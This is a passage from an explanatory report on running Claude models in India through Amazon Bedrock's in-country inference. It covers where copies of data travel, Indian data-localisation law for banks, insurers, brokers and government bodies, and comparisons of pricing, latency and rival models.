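The Standard tier could send the report outside India. AWS keeps filter requests within the customer's "geography", which for India has meant Asia-Pacific. When AWS introduced the feature in 2025, the Asia-Pacific filter profile covered Mumbai, Tokyo, Seoul, Osaka, Singapore and Sydney, according to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails がクロスリージョン推論をサポートしました*, an article from the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod. With that profile, AWS could check the knee report in Tokyo before Claude read it in Hyderabad. AWS may have added an India-only filter profile since then, so the insurer should check the list of Regions before turning on the filter. It should not assume that the log of where Claude ran will show where the filter ran.

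Data can also leave India through outside tools. When Claude on Bedrock needs information it doesn't have, it can send a structured request for a search or database lookup to the insurer's software, which carries it out and returns the result. If Claude asks for "knee replacement cost, diabetic patient aged 58, Pune" and the software passes this to an American search company, part of the medical report has left India. Anthropic's guide lists built-in web search, and a built-in connector to outside services, as unavailable on Bedrock for Haiku 4.5 and older models. With those models, the insurer's own developers must have written any connections to outside services, so they can give the compliance officer a list of them. They can also strip personal details from queries or allow connections only to approved addresses.

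Smaller insurers will often buy a claims assistant instead of building one, and the supplier may call Bedrock from its own AWS account. The supplier then chooses the profile and the retention mode, and any request log is stored in an account the insurer can't inspect. Naviga, which makes software for media companies, gives an example of supplier disclosure in *AWS Bedrock*, where it says it will use the Region a customer specifies, such as Frankfurt for those in the EU. A similar promise of "Mumbai" would not be enough for an Indian insurer, because software in Mumbai can call a global profile. The contract should name the India profile and specify where the supplier keeps its logs.

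AWS's own products may also process data in another Region. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in AWS's terms that allows some services to use "the optimal AWS Region" to process content. The June version of the terms listed CloudWatch among the services with AI features that run on Bedrock. If an engineer used such a feature to search the request log for errors, extracts from medical reports might go to a Region the insurer did not choose. AWS's documentation for each feature should list the Regions it uses.

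### Every copy of the medical report

| Copy | Location and lifetime | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Original in the claims system | Wherever the insurer stores claims, until deletion | Storage Region and deletion rule |
| Request while Opus 5 processes it | Mumbai or Hyderabad, briefly | India profile, plus a block on other profiles |
| AWS's retained copy | None by default for Opus 5 | Retention mode, ideally `none` in both Regions |
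| Cached text | Probably Mumbai or Hyderabad, for a short time | Cache markers in the insurer's code |
| Text in the content filter | Possibly another Asia-Pacific country with the Standard tier | Guardrails tier and filter profile |
| Request log | Mumbai, with no end date by default in CloudWatch | Logging switch, and separate deletion rules for CloudWatch and S3 |
| Activity log | Mumbai, without the report's text | CloudTrail settings |
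| Claude's summary | The claim file, and any email the handler sends | Claims system and email settings |
| Search or database query | The tool operator's servers, on the operator's terms | Tool code, network rules and the operator's contract |
| Backup | Any Region in the backup plan | Backup Region and expiry date |
| Test or support file | Wherever an employee puts it | Staff rules and access permissions |
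| Supplier's copy, if any | The supplier's AWS account | Contract with the supplier |

The India profile determines the country only for the request, the cache and anything AWS retains from the request. The insurer decides where most of the rest goes. The two-paragraph summary is easy to overlook because it looks like the assistant's work rather than the claimant's data, but it repeats his diagnosis. If a handler emails it to a colleague, the email creates another copy that Bedrock settings don't control.

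### Does the data "stay in India"?

In August, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Claude AI In-Country Inference To India via Amazon Bedrock* said the service would help regulated organisations keep sensitive data within India. The word "help" is about right. The Mahindra Group's stronger statement in Business Standard may well be accurate if the group also keeps its logs, backups and filters in India, but Mahindra would have done much of the work to set that up itself.

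Anthropic's narrower October promise holds for requests that use the India profile. AWS's promises about storage also hold fairly well for these three models, but they may not last. AWS's product page says Bedrock "never shares your data with model providers", yet for part of 2026 AWS offered a mode that did so for one model, Fable 5. Customers had to opt in, so those who kept the default settings shared nothing. Still, a company that relied on AWS's statement to tell its claimants "never" and then adopted Fable 5 that summer would have had to correct that claim.

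The insurer could truthfully tell the man in Pune that Claude processes his report in India and that Anthropic cannot see it. Before adding that his data stays in India, it would need to check every row of the table, starting with the content filter and the backups. The insurer may have set up either one, for sensible but unrelated reasons, in a way that has already sent a copy abroad.

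## Does Indian law require AI processing to stay in the country?

In most cases, Indian law does not require AI processing to stay in the country. As of December 2026, an Indian company that meets certain conditions can generally send personal data to an AI model abroad. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 will allow transfers abroad by default when its main provisions take effect in May 2027. Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026), published the day after the Claude launch, reported that India has no blanket rule on where companies store or process personal data.

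The main exception is for stockbrokers and other securities firms, whose regulator restricts where data is stored and processed. The rules for payments and insurance restrict where data is stored, so they can still apply to an AI system that leaves a copy abroad. For government bodies, the strictest limits are likely to be in their own contracts and policies.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "processing". The central bank's guidance on payment data distinguishes processing from storage and has different rules for each. In the data protection Act, processing includes storage, collection, sharing and erasure. A compliance officer told that a company may "process" data abroad therefore needs to know which law is meant.

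### The data protection Act before and after May 2027

The Act applies to data fiduciaries, meaning anyone who decides why and how to process digital personal data, including companies and government departments. The official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), defines personal data as any data about an identifiable individual. The bank in Mumbai is the data fiduciary for its customer's complaint letter, and AWS is its data processor. The Act also covers processing abroad connected with offering goods or services to people in India, so the bank would have the same duties if Claude processed the letter in Tokyo.

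Section 16(1) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act lets the central government restrict transfers of personal data to countries it names in a notification (Indian Kanoon, *Section 16 in THE DIGITAL PERSONAL DATA PROTECTION ACT, 2023*, 2023). Companies do not need approval to send data anywhere else. In *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*, a column for the legal news site Bar and Bench, Dhumal called the list of restricted countries a "negative list" and reported in September 2026 that the government had not published one. If it does, companies using a global profile will have trouble complying, because they cannot control which country Bedrock sends their requests to. The India profile avoids this problem by keeping processing in India.

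The second subsection preserves any stricter Indian law on transfers, so the rules for payments, insurance and securities continue to apply alongside the Act.

Rule 13 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025 also gives the government a stronger power over "significant data fiduciaries", organisations that it designates for extra duties. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* (2025), the government can, on expert advice, identify types of personal data that these organisations must not transfer outside India. The ban would also cover related traffic data, presumably records of the data's movement. A designated bank could not send the restricted data through a global profile even if AWS kept no copy. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring in-country inference, but the government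 would have to both designate the organisation and issue an order about particular data.

None of this is in force yet. The government is introducing the Act in three stages. The first, on 13 November 2025, covered definitions and the new Data Protection Board. The second, a year later, covered consent managers, firms that let people give and withdraw consent. The third includes section 16 and most other duties, and DPDP Wiki's *Section 16* gives its date as 13 May 2027. DPDP Wiki's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) also lists Rule 13 as not yet in force. A government order that India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reported in October dealt instead with consent for children and people with disabilities, and with data audits.

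Until May 2027, companies must follow the older SPDI Rules, named after "sensitive personal data or information". The rules let a company send personal information abroad if the recipient protects it to the same standard. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, the company also needs the person's consent, unless the transfer is necessary to perform a contract with them. The insurer handling the knee operation in Pune might argue that it needs Claude to perform its contract with the policyholder. That argument is weaker for processing abroad now that Claude is available in India, so getting consent would be safer.

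From May 2027, the bank and the insurer will have duties that apply wherever the data is processed. They will need consent or another ground the Act accepts, and a valid contract with AWS. They will be responsible for what AWS does on their behalf, and will have to report any breach to the Board and to each person affected. They will also have to ensure that personal data is complete and accurate if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. If Claude's summary omits the line in the hospital report that supports the claim, the insurer will be responsible, even if the request was processed in Hyderabad.

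### Payment data

The best-known localisation rule comes from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank. On 6 April 2018, it gave payment system operators six months to start storing all their payment data only in India. According to the RBI's guidance, *Storage of Payment System Data*, the order applies to every authorised operator and to all banks in India. The order also covers the gateways, software vendors and other companies they hire, but the authorised operators must ensure compliance.

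The order covers the full details of a transaction, which can include the customer's name, phone number and government identity numbers, account details, passwords and PINs, and the time and amount of the payment. If a payment crosses India's border, companies may also keep a copy of the domestic part abroad. Some foreign banks have older permission to store banking data abroad, but they must still keep data on domestic payments only in India.

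The rule for processing is much looser. The RBI's guidance says there is "no bar on processing of payment transactions outside India". A company that processes a payment abroad must delete the data there and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. It cannot keep a copy abroad for later customer disputes and must retrieve the details from India when it needs them.

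The complaint letter about a double card payment is a harder case. The order may not cover the letter itself, because it is not a payment message. But the bank's software would probably add the matching payment records to the request so that Claude could investigate, and the order does cover those. The guidance does not mention AI models, but if its rule for payments applies, the bank could send the records to Claude abroad as long as no copy stayed there for more than a day. That might work with Opus 5, but not with a Fable model on a global profile, because AWS could retain the request abroad for longer.

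With the India profile, the bank does not have to settle whether the law requires AI processing to stay in India, but it must still keep its logs and backups there. A government-approved auditor must review storage, database maintenance and the restoration of backups, and could easily find a nightly copy to Singapore.

In June 2022, Dutta reported in Business Standard that the RBI was considering requiring payments to be processed within India. The RBI's published guidance still allows processing abroad, but a bank planning a system for the next ten years might reasonably expect that to change.

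### Banks' technology contracts

The RBI also regulates how banks outsource their technology. Its current rules for commercial banks, the *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Managing Risks in Outsourcing) Directions* (2025), date from 28 November 2025. Banks had to bring existing contracts into line by 10 April 2026 at the latest. The Directions do not apply to small finance banks, payments banks or regional rural banks. Branches of foreign banks may depart from the technology rules if the RBI accepts their reasons.

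These rules cover "material" outsourcing, including cloud services. A service is material if its failure could significantly affect the bank's operations, or if a leak from it could seriously affect customers. A complaints assistant that reads account numbers would probably count as material.

The bank's agreement must cover "storage of data only in India (as applicable) as per extant regulatory requirements". This term requires storage in India only where another rule, such as the payment data order, requires it. The RBI used almost the same words in its *Master Direction on Outsourcing of Information Technology Services* (2023), which it has since withdrawn.

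The Directions do not require banks to process data in India, and they set conditions for using a supplier in a foreign country. The bank must monitor that country's politics and laws, specify which law governs the contract, and make sure it and the RBI can audit the supplier and still get the records if the supplier goes bankrupt. A bank that uses the India profile, under a contract with an Indian AWS company, has a good argument that these conditions don't apply to its use of Claude, but that argument would be much harder to make with the global profile.

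Different conditions may apply if the bank hires another firm to handle complaints and that firm uses Claude. The RBI treats document processing and back-office work as outsourced financial services, which it covers in a separate chapter of rules. If the firm is abroad, the bank must keep all original records in India. It must also make sure that the foreign regulator does not gain access to its Indian data merely because the processing happens there. Wherever the firm is, the bank cannot outsource decisions such as whether to approve a loan.

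Legal Wires explains that the RBI cares about location mainly because it must be able to inspect banks' data. The Directions therefore give the RBI the right to inspect the supplier and its subcontractors. Banks must also list the key companies in their suppliers' supply chains, which for Claude would presumably include Anthropic. They must report cyber incidents to the RBI within six hours of the supplier detecting them, keep control of the encryption keys in their cloud systems, and have a plan for leaving each supplier. In-country inference does not meet any of these duties.

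On 31 July 2026, the RBI merged 628 supervisory circulars into 64 Directions, so some banks' compliance manuals will now cite circulars that no longer exist. The merger kept the substance "as is", according to the RBI's press release, *Reserve Bank of India issues Consolidated Supervisory Directions* (2026). The outsourcing Directions come from a different department and appear unaffected. But according to the industry body DSCI (2026), the new set includes Directions on cybersecurity and technology risk for commercial banks, which took effect immediately. A bank deploying Claude has to check those as well.

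### Insurance records

Regulations issued by the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India in January 2025, reproduced by TaxGuru (2025), require every insurer to hold its records of policies issued and claims made in India "in data centres located and maintained in India only". Insurers and intermediaries must also keep all other legally required records at their main Indian office, at their other offices or in Indian data centres. A July 2025 circular, also covered by TaxGuru, applies the duty to all records that foreign reinsurers' branches and Lloyd's India collect.

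This is a storage rule. The insurer's board must approve a policy that covers processing records, along with security, backups and disaster recovery, but the regulations do not specify where that processing must happen. They also have no equivalent of the RBI's 24-hour limit, so it is unclear whether a copy that exists abroad for a few seconds counts as "held" there. If the insurer in Pune sent the knee report through a global profile, its lawyers could argue that Claude had only read the report and that the record had stayed in India, an argument they would not need with the India profile.

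The insurer's backups are more likely to break the storage rule. An old disaster recovery plan that copies claim files to Singapore breaks it even if Claude runs only in Mumbai.

The regulations also require the insurer to keep most records for at least ten years after the last transaction or the end of the policy. If a claims handler relies on Claude's summary to reject a claim, that summary probably belongs in the claim file and should be kept as long as the rest of it. The insurer can delete the request log much sooner if it is only a duplicate. The data protection Act's general duty to erase data, which starts in May 2027, exempts records that the law requires a company to keep.

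### Stockbrokers and other securities firms

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates stock markets, has the clearest rule on processing. Its *Framework for Adoption of Cloud Services by SEBI Regulated Entities*, issued as a circular on 6 March 2023 (SEBI, 2023), applies to the firms SEBI regulates when they use cloud services.

These firms may use only cloud providers that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has empanelled, or approved. The provider's data centre should also have passed an audit by the government testing agency STQC or an equivalent body. Suppliers of cloud-based software or development platforms must store and process a firm's data only in empanelled data centres, according to the extracts published by TaxTMI. The security company Thales summarises the rules as requiring firms to store and process data within India's jurisdiction.

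A stockbroker that wants Claude to summarise clients' calls and flag possible mis-selling cannot use a global profile, because Bedrock could process a transcript in a data centre that is not on the ministry's list. With the India profile, the broker still has to confirm that the Mumbai and Hyderabad data centres are both on the list and have valid audits.

The rule covers processing, so it also restricts tools around Claude that an insurer might be able to use. A content filter that checks each transcript in Tokyo would break the rule even if it stored nothing. If the broker buys its assistant from a software company, it also has to check that company's cloud provider. SEBI holds the broker responsible for any violation, whoever caused it.

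SEBI's separate cybersecurity framework had a localisation clause that would have required firms to keep their data in India even when outside suppliers held it. Deloitte reported that a SEBI clarification put the clause on hold for further consultation and moved some firms' deadlines to April 2025. The hold does not apply to the localisation rules in SEBI's cloud framework, which is a different circular. Brokers should check whether SEBI has since decided what to do with the clause.

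A bank may have to follow SEBI's rules for part of its business. If it is also a depository participant, meaning it holds customers' shares in electronic form, the RBI's more permissive approach may not apply to that work.

### Does government data have to stay in India?

Anthropic said in August that the data in many of its public-sector partnerships is "exactly the kind of personal data that cannot leave the country". It did not name a law in the statement as quoted by NDTV.

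The data protection Act contains no general ban on processing personal data abroad. The State can be a data fiduciary under the Act, so from May 2027 the same transfer provision will apply to a state health department as to a shop. The Act's rules on how the State processes personal data, which DPDP Wiki treats separately from transfers, give government bodies more freedom than companies. Government bodies can use personal data to carry out any function under Indian law, and can reuse data from certain official databases to decide who gets a benefit. They will have to meet set standards when they use data for benefits, but the Act exempts the State from its rules in some cases.

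A ban on moving data abroad is more likely to come from an agency's terms for purchasing technology. The ministry's list of approved cloud providers, which SEBI relies on, exists mainly for government buyers. A tender can require a provider from the list, an audited data centre and processing within India. A state can also have its own policy, and policing or defence data may come under separate secrecy rules.

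Anthropic's statement is therefore plausible for particular projects. If a state health department has told Anthropic that patients' records must not leave India, the India profile removes an obstacle to that project. But the statement is too broad as a description of Indian law. An official who took it literally might refuse a useful service that the law allows, or might assume that the India profile meets every condition in a tender when it meets only the one about where Claude runs.

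### A legal duty or a "business imperative"?

Mohit Kapoor of the Mahindra Group gave a different reason for wanting Claude in India. In October, he spoke of the data protection Act "making data sovereignty a business imperative", Business Standard reported. The Act does not require Mahindra to keep its data or its AI processing in India. When he spoke, the Act's section on sending data abroad was still seven months from taking effect, and it will allow transfers to any country the government has not restricted.

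Kapoor said "business imperative", not "legal duty", and there are sound business reasons to prepare early. The government could restrict data transfers to a country by notification, or designate a group as large as Mahindra as a significant data fiduciary and order it to keep some data in India. A company already using the India profile would have little to change. Any Mahindra company that a financial regulator supervises may already have stricter duties under that regulator's rules, rather than under the Act.

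Dhumal complained that consultants and software vendors were telling clients to rewrite their cloud and outsourcing contracts as if the transfer rules already applied. She argued that clients should know which changes the law requires now and which are merely prudent because of what is coming in 2027.

A company's reason for keeping data in India matters most when something goes wrong or when keeping it there costs more. A stockbroker that processes client data in Tokyo has broken its regulator's rules and may face penalties. A software company that uses foreign servers after promising a customer to use only Indian ones has broken a contract, even if no law required the promise. When the RBI tells a bank to weigh the risks of processing data in several locations, the bank makes the decision, but an inspector may ask to see its reasoning. A retailer that keeps product questions in India out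 of caution can stop at any time.

Sellers have some interest in letting buyers confuse these cases, since it is easier to get spending approved for a legal duty than for a precaution. *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* (Mboizi, 2026) more carefully describes the equivalent service for OpenAI's models as an option that can support compliance but does not guarantee it.

### What each organisation must do

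The table leaves out the data protection Act's general duties on consent, security and breaches. These duties will apply to all four organisations from 13 May 2027, subject to the State's exemptions.

| Organisation | What must stay in India | What in-country inference settles | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Stored payment data, though a copy of the domestic part of a cross-border payment may also be abroad | Whether sending payment details to Claude breaks the 24-hour limit, and probably the conditions for foreign suppliers | Keep logs and backups of payment data in India; allow RBI inspections; control encryption keys; report incidents within six hours; plan for leaving the supplier |
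| Insurer | Policy and claim records, and other records the law requires | Whether a claim record that Claude reads is briefly "held" abroad | Keep backups in India; keep most records for at least ten years; have the board approve a records policy |
| Stockbroker | Data stored or processed in the cloud, which must be in approved data centres | The country where Claude runs, but not whether the data centre is approved | Check the approval and audit of both Regions; check filters, logs and software suppliers |
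| State agency | Whatever its contracts, policies or specific laws require; the Act has no general ban on transfers | Any requirement to run the model in India | Check the tender's terms on storage and approved providers; meet the standards for benefits data from May 2027 |

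## What does local processing cost, and how does it compare with rival services?

Processing a Claude request in India probably costs 10% more than sending it through the global profile. Being limited to older models is a bigger drawback. Opus 5.5, which Indian customers can use through global routing, is cheaper than the Opus 5 they can use locally, and Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much as Haiku 4.5 for most prompts. OpenAI's local service on Bedrock also leaves out the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family.

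### The 10% premium

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 10% premium for regional routing on Bedrock for Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and all later models. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), effective from 31 August, gives each model one regional price for both single-Region processing and geographic profiles. AWS classes the India profile as geographic, so the premium should apply to it.

Neither document mentions India, however, and the price list came out five weeks before the launch. Anthropic also says that Bedrock's regional pricing is independent of its own. US government customers pay 20% more than the global price for Opus 5, so the 10% premium does not apply everywhere. A bank can find the rate for India by sending test requests and checking its AWS bill. The charges appear under Anthropic's name, so a finance team that filters the bill for "Bedrock" could miss them.

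Anthropic says the 10% premium reflects the cost of dedicated regional capacity. American companies pay the same premium to keep their requests in the United States. If the 10% premium holds, Claude will cost the same in Mumbai as on a US profile. AWS charges more in India than in the US for many other models. For example, its Bedrock price page lists DeepSeek v3.2, an open-weight model, at $0.62 per million input tokens in US Regions and $0.74 in Mumbai, or 19% more.

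### A bank's monthly bill

Suppose the bank in Mumbai uses Claude on 500,000 complaint letters a month. Each request contains 4,000 input tokens (the letter, the instructions and the matching payment records), and Claude returns 800 tokens. Over the month the bank sends 2 billion tokens and receives 400 million. The table uses list prices, assumes the 10% premium and leaves out taxes and discounts.

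| Model | Global price per million tokens, input / output | India price | Global bill | India bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $5.50 / $27.50 | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $2.20 / $11 | $8,000 | $8,800 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $1.10 / $5.50 | $4,000 | $4,400 |

With Opus 5, each letter costs 4.4 cents to process in India and 4 cents through the global profile. The bank would pay an extra $2,000 a month, which is small compared with the cost of a clerk's time or a dispute with a regulator. Choosing Sonnet 5 instead would cut the India bill by $13,200 a month.

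The amount of reasoning also affects the bill more than the 10% premium does. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 reason before answering unless a developer turns this off, and Anthropic charges for that reasoning as output. If reasoning raised the output from 800 to 1,600 tokens per letter, the India bill for Opus 5 would rise by $11,000. A bank trying to control costs should therefore test how much reasoning its letters need before worrying about the premium.

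The Haiku figures are slightly too high for a fair comparison, because newer Claude models, including Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, split the same text into about 30% more tokens than Haiku 4.5 does. If the bank counted its 4,000 tokens with Sonnet 5, processing the same letters with Haiku 4.5 in India would cost about $3,400 a month. The difference varies with the text, so a bank with many letters in Hindi or Marathi should measure it on its own mail.

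Anthropic's list prices are in US dollars, so for a bank that earns rupees, a 10% fall in the rupee against the dollar would raise the bill by about as much as the premium does.

### Discounts for repeated text and overnight work

Caching can save far more than regional routing adds to the bill. The insurer in Pune sends forty pages of policy wording with every medical report. If that wording comes to 30,000 tokens, processing it without caching on Opus 5 in India costs 16.5 cents per report, or $16.50 for a hundred reports.

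Suppose the insurer instead stores the wording in the one-hour cache and sends all hundred reports within the hour. The wording costs 33 cents in the first request, because writing to that cache costs twice the normal input price. It costs 1.65 cents in each of the other 99, because reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price. The total for the wording is $1.96. This assumes that Bedrock finds the cached wording every time, which may not happen if it moves some requests between Mumbai and Hyderabad.

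Batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later, halves the price of Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's price list includes a regional batch price for both models, so the discount should be available through the India profile. At that price, the bank could use Opus 5 to look for patterns in all of a month's letters for $11,000. The list has no regional batch price for Sonnet 5, so overnight work costs only 25% more with Opus 5 than with Sonnet 5.

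### The models missing from India

Anthropic lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, newer versions of the three models in the India launch, for global routing. Customers in Mumbai can also use the global profile for Fable, Anthropic's line above Opus, whose newest version is Fable 5.2. AWS can add India profiles for more models, so a customer should check Bedrock's current list before designing a system around the launch models.

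The next table shows the bank's monthly bill for the newer models at Anthropic's prices. AWS will probably charge the same for global routing, since its global prices matched Anthropic's in the August list. Anthropic's price page does not yet list Fable 5.2, so the table uses Fable 5.1.

| Newer model, global routing | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly bill | Nearest model in India |
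|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $40,000 | None |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $16,000 | Opus 5, $22,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $8,000 | Sonnet 5, $8,800 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $400 | Haiku 4.5, about $3,400 for the same text |

For a bank that would otherwise use the newest Opus, keeping requests in India therefore costs 37.5% more, not 10%. For simple work in bulk, the difference is more than eightfold. A company that sorts ten million short customer messages a month might well decide to remove names and account numbers first and send the rest abroad. (Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, but few customer messages are that long.)

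Anthropic's October statement, as Business Standard reported it, gave no reason for choosing these models. Other regions also lack a local profile for Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model has global and US profiles but no European, Japanese or Asia-Pacific ones. Anthropic may be short of computers for its largest models, or it may want to bring a model to a few places before others. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

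Any of the three local models can probably summarise a two-page complaint well enough, and a clerk will read the result. Their lower ability is likely to matter more for long, difficult work, such as tracing a fraud through thousands of transactions or rewriting an old banking program. Much of the programming involves no customer data, so a bank could use Fable or Opus 5.5 for it through the global profile. The bank would need a separate AWS account exempt from its ban on global profiles, and strict rules about what programmers may put there.

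The local models also lack some features. Haiku 4.5 accepts 200,000 tokens at once, a fifth of Haiku 5.5's limit, and does not support the ready-made tools that let newer models operate a computer or a web browser. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 do support those tools. Opus 5.5 lets developers change how hard the model thinks partway through a conversation, but Opus 5 does not. Developers also cannot insert new system instructions mid-conversation with Sonnet 5, as they can with Sonnet 5.5.

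Other limits apply to Claude on Bedrock in every region. Customers cannot upload a file once and refer to it in later requests, so the insurer has to resend the scanned hospital report with every question about it. Each request can be at most 20 MB, and a long scanned report could reach that size long before it reached the token limit. Bedrock also lacks Anthropic's built-in tool for running code and the faster, more expensive mode for Opus.

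### Why capacity is scarcer in one country

To answer a request, Bedrock needs a computer whose chips already have the model loaded. If the request has to stay in India, Bedrock cannot send it to an idle computer in Frankfurt.

Peaks in demand make local processing expensive. Suppose Indian customers normally need 100 computers but need 400 during Diwali, a fourfold increase that is within the range AWS gives for Indian peaks. To serve them all locally, AWS would have to install 400 and leave 300 idle for most of the year. If it installed fewer, some requests would wait or fail in the busiest week. In a worldwide pool of 5,000 computers, the extra 300 would be only 6%, and many of the computers would be in places where it was night and local demand was probably lower. AWS accordingly promotes global routing for its higher throughput, especially during unplanned peaks.

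Offering more models divides local capacity further. AWS has promised to keep Opus 5 until at least July 2027, so if it brought Opus 5.5 to India, it would need computers for both. A small market may not have enough demand to justify every version, which could explain why the Indian list is short.

The complaints desk in the example would average about 190,000 input tokens a minute if it worked eight hours a day for 22 days a month, with higher peaks. AWS sets default limits on each account's use and may change them according to Region and payment history. Before the festival season, the bank should check its limit for the India profile and request an increase if necessary.

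Amazon plans to spend more than $21 billion on cloud infrastructure in India from 2026 to 2030, Mboizi reports, or a little over $4 billion a year. The money will expand data centre capacity in both Indian Regions, and Amazon recently began building a new data centre in Hyderabad. The plan covers all of AWS's business, and Amazon has not said in the plan how much will go to AI or to Claude.

The chips that serve Claude in India are also unspecified. AWS designs its own AI chips and buys others from Nvidia, but its technical summaries of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 do not identify which ones run the models. Most customers do not need to know, because they pay by the token and cannot choose the hardware. An institution that wants its own hardware could consider the version of Claude for customers' data centres described in Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026).

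### Is local processing faster?

Business Standard reported that customers mentioned lower latency, meaning a shorter wait for an answer, as a benefit of the India launch, but it gave no measurements. Given the distances involved, local processing probably does save time, but only a little for most uses.

Northern Virginia, where AWS has a large Region, is about 13,000 km from Mumbai. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 km a second, so a signal needs at least 0.13 seconds to go there and back, and somewhat longer in practice because cables do not run in a straight line. At the same speed, a round trip between Mumbai and Hyderabad takes less than 0.01 seconds. The clerk waits several seconds for Claude to write a draft reply, and would hardly notice the difference.

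The time saved could matter in a phone conversation with a voice assistant, where people notice short pauses. It also adds up when an agent calls the model many times in a row. An agent that makes fifty calls to investigate a disputed payment would save at least 6.5 seconds if all of them would otherwise have gone to Virginia. It would save less if Bedrock sent some of the global requests to Singapore, and nothing if Bedrock processed them all in Mumbai, as the global profile allows.

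At busy times, local processing might be slower, because waiting one second for a free computer in Hyderabad takes longer than sending a request to Virginia and back. The customers Business Standard cited also named resilience as a benefit. Two Indian Regions are more resilient than one, but a worldwide pool is more resilient still, and Anthropic recommends global routing to customers who want the greatest availability.

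A bank could measure all this in an afternoon by sending the same invented letters through both profiles and timing when the first and last words of each reply arrive. It should repeat the test on a busy day, because a quiet day's average would not show how long customers wait during a festival sale.

### OpenAI's models on the same servers

The closest rivals to Claude's Indian service are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, which also run on Bedrock. AWS has offered them with processing in India since 18 August 2026. Amazon recommends Terra for everyday business work and Luna for fast, high-volume tasks such as summarising and sorting. It markets the Claude and OpenAI services to the same customers, and its suggested uses for the OpenAI models include identity checks and regulatory filings at banks.

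AWS makes almost the same promise about location for these models as for Claude, but it keeps any OpenAI content that its abuse checks flag.

Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, has no India profile, and Mboizi reported in September that neither AWS nor OpenAI had explained why. Anthropic's local range looks stronger because it includes a model from the large Opus line, but it leaves out Fable. An Indian customer who wants either company's best model on Bedrock has to accept processing abroad.

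OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% at the end of July. AWS's price page gives their cost in US Regions, where Terra is $2.20 per million input tokens and $13.20 per million output tokens, and Luna is $0.22 and $1.32. If the Indian prices are the same, the bank's 2 billion input tokens and 400 million output tokens would cost:

| Model processed in India | Monthly bill |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | $22,000 |
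| GPT-5.6 Terra | $9,680 |
| Sonnet 5 | $8,800 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $4,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $968 |

Terra and Sonnet 5 are priced closely enough that differences in token use could decide which is cheaper. OpenAI's models split text into tokens differently, so the same passage would produce a different count, and the models may also use different numbers of tokens for reasoning. Luna is so much cheaper than Haiku 4.5 that these differences are unlikely to close the gap. Anthropic currently has no model that matches Luna's price for simple tasks that have to stay in India.

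Sonnet 5 has an advantage for very long documents. Terra's input price doubles and its output price rises by half when a customer uses its long context window, which goes beyond 272,000 tokens. Sonnet 5 costs the same per token up to its limit of a million tokens. An insurer checking a patient's entire medical history in one request would pay half as much per input token with Sonnet 5 as with Terra.

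Customers don't have to commit to either company. Bedrock's common request format, Converse, works with both companies' models, so a developer who uses it can switch from Sonnet 5 to Terra with fairly small changes. The bank could send simple letters to Luna and difficult ones to Opus 5, all within India and on the same AWS bill. It would still have to test each model on its own letters, because a cheaper model saves no money if its summaries leave out the disputed amount.

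### Claude through Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's price list shows no Claude service limited to India on Google's or Microsoft's cloud. On Google's cloud, regional processing costs 10% more than global processing, as on Bedrock. In the version that Google manages, customers can keep requests to Sonnet 4.6 and some older models within a single region. For newer models, Google offers "multi-region" processing, in which requests can move between data centres across a wider area. That would help an Indian bank only if all those data centres were in India.

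Microsoft's terms are less suitable for keeping requests in India. The August price list has only global prices for Claude on Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models. The only option on Anthropic's price page for keeping requests in a single country is for the United States.

Besides Claude, Google sells its own Gemini models and Microsoft sells OpenAI's, and both set separate terms for where those models run. A bank comparing them with Claude on Bedrock should ask exactly which model versions run in India and whether requests can move abroad when the Indian servers are full. It should also ask for a written promise that covers processing as well as storage.

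### Local processing elsewhere in Asia

India received local Claude processing about a year after Japan and Australia. *Introducing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference* (AWS, 2025) announced in October 2025 that customers in those two countries could have Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 requests processed in their own geography. South Korea and Singapore followed on 29 September 2026, six days before India, according to *Claude Opus 5 y Sonnet 5 llegan a Seúl y Singapur* (Blanco, 2026).

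| Country | Opus 5 processed locally | Sonnet 5 processed locally | Where a request may run |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | Mumbai or Hyderabad |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Sydney or Melbourne |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Seoul only |
| Singapore | No | Yes | Singapore only |
| Japan | No | No | Anywhere, through the global profile |

India's terms are ordinary for the region. Anthropic lists the same regional price for India, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. India's service is most like Australia's, which also uses two Regions in one country. South Korea's is simpler because the request, the logs and the bill all stay in Seoul, but customers there have no second Region to take over when Seoul is full. Customers in Singapore who want Opus have to send their requests abroad.

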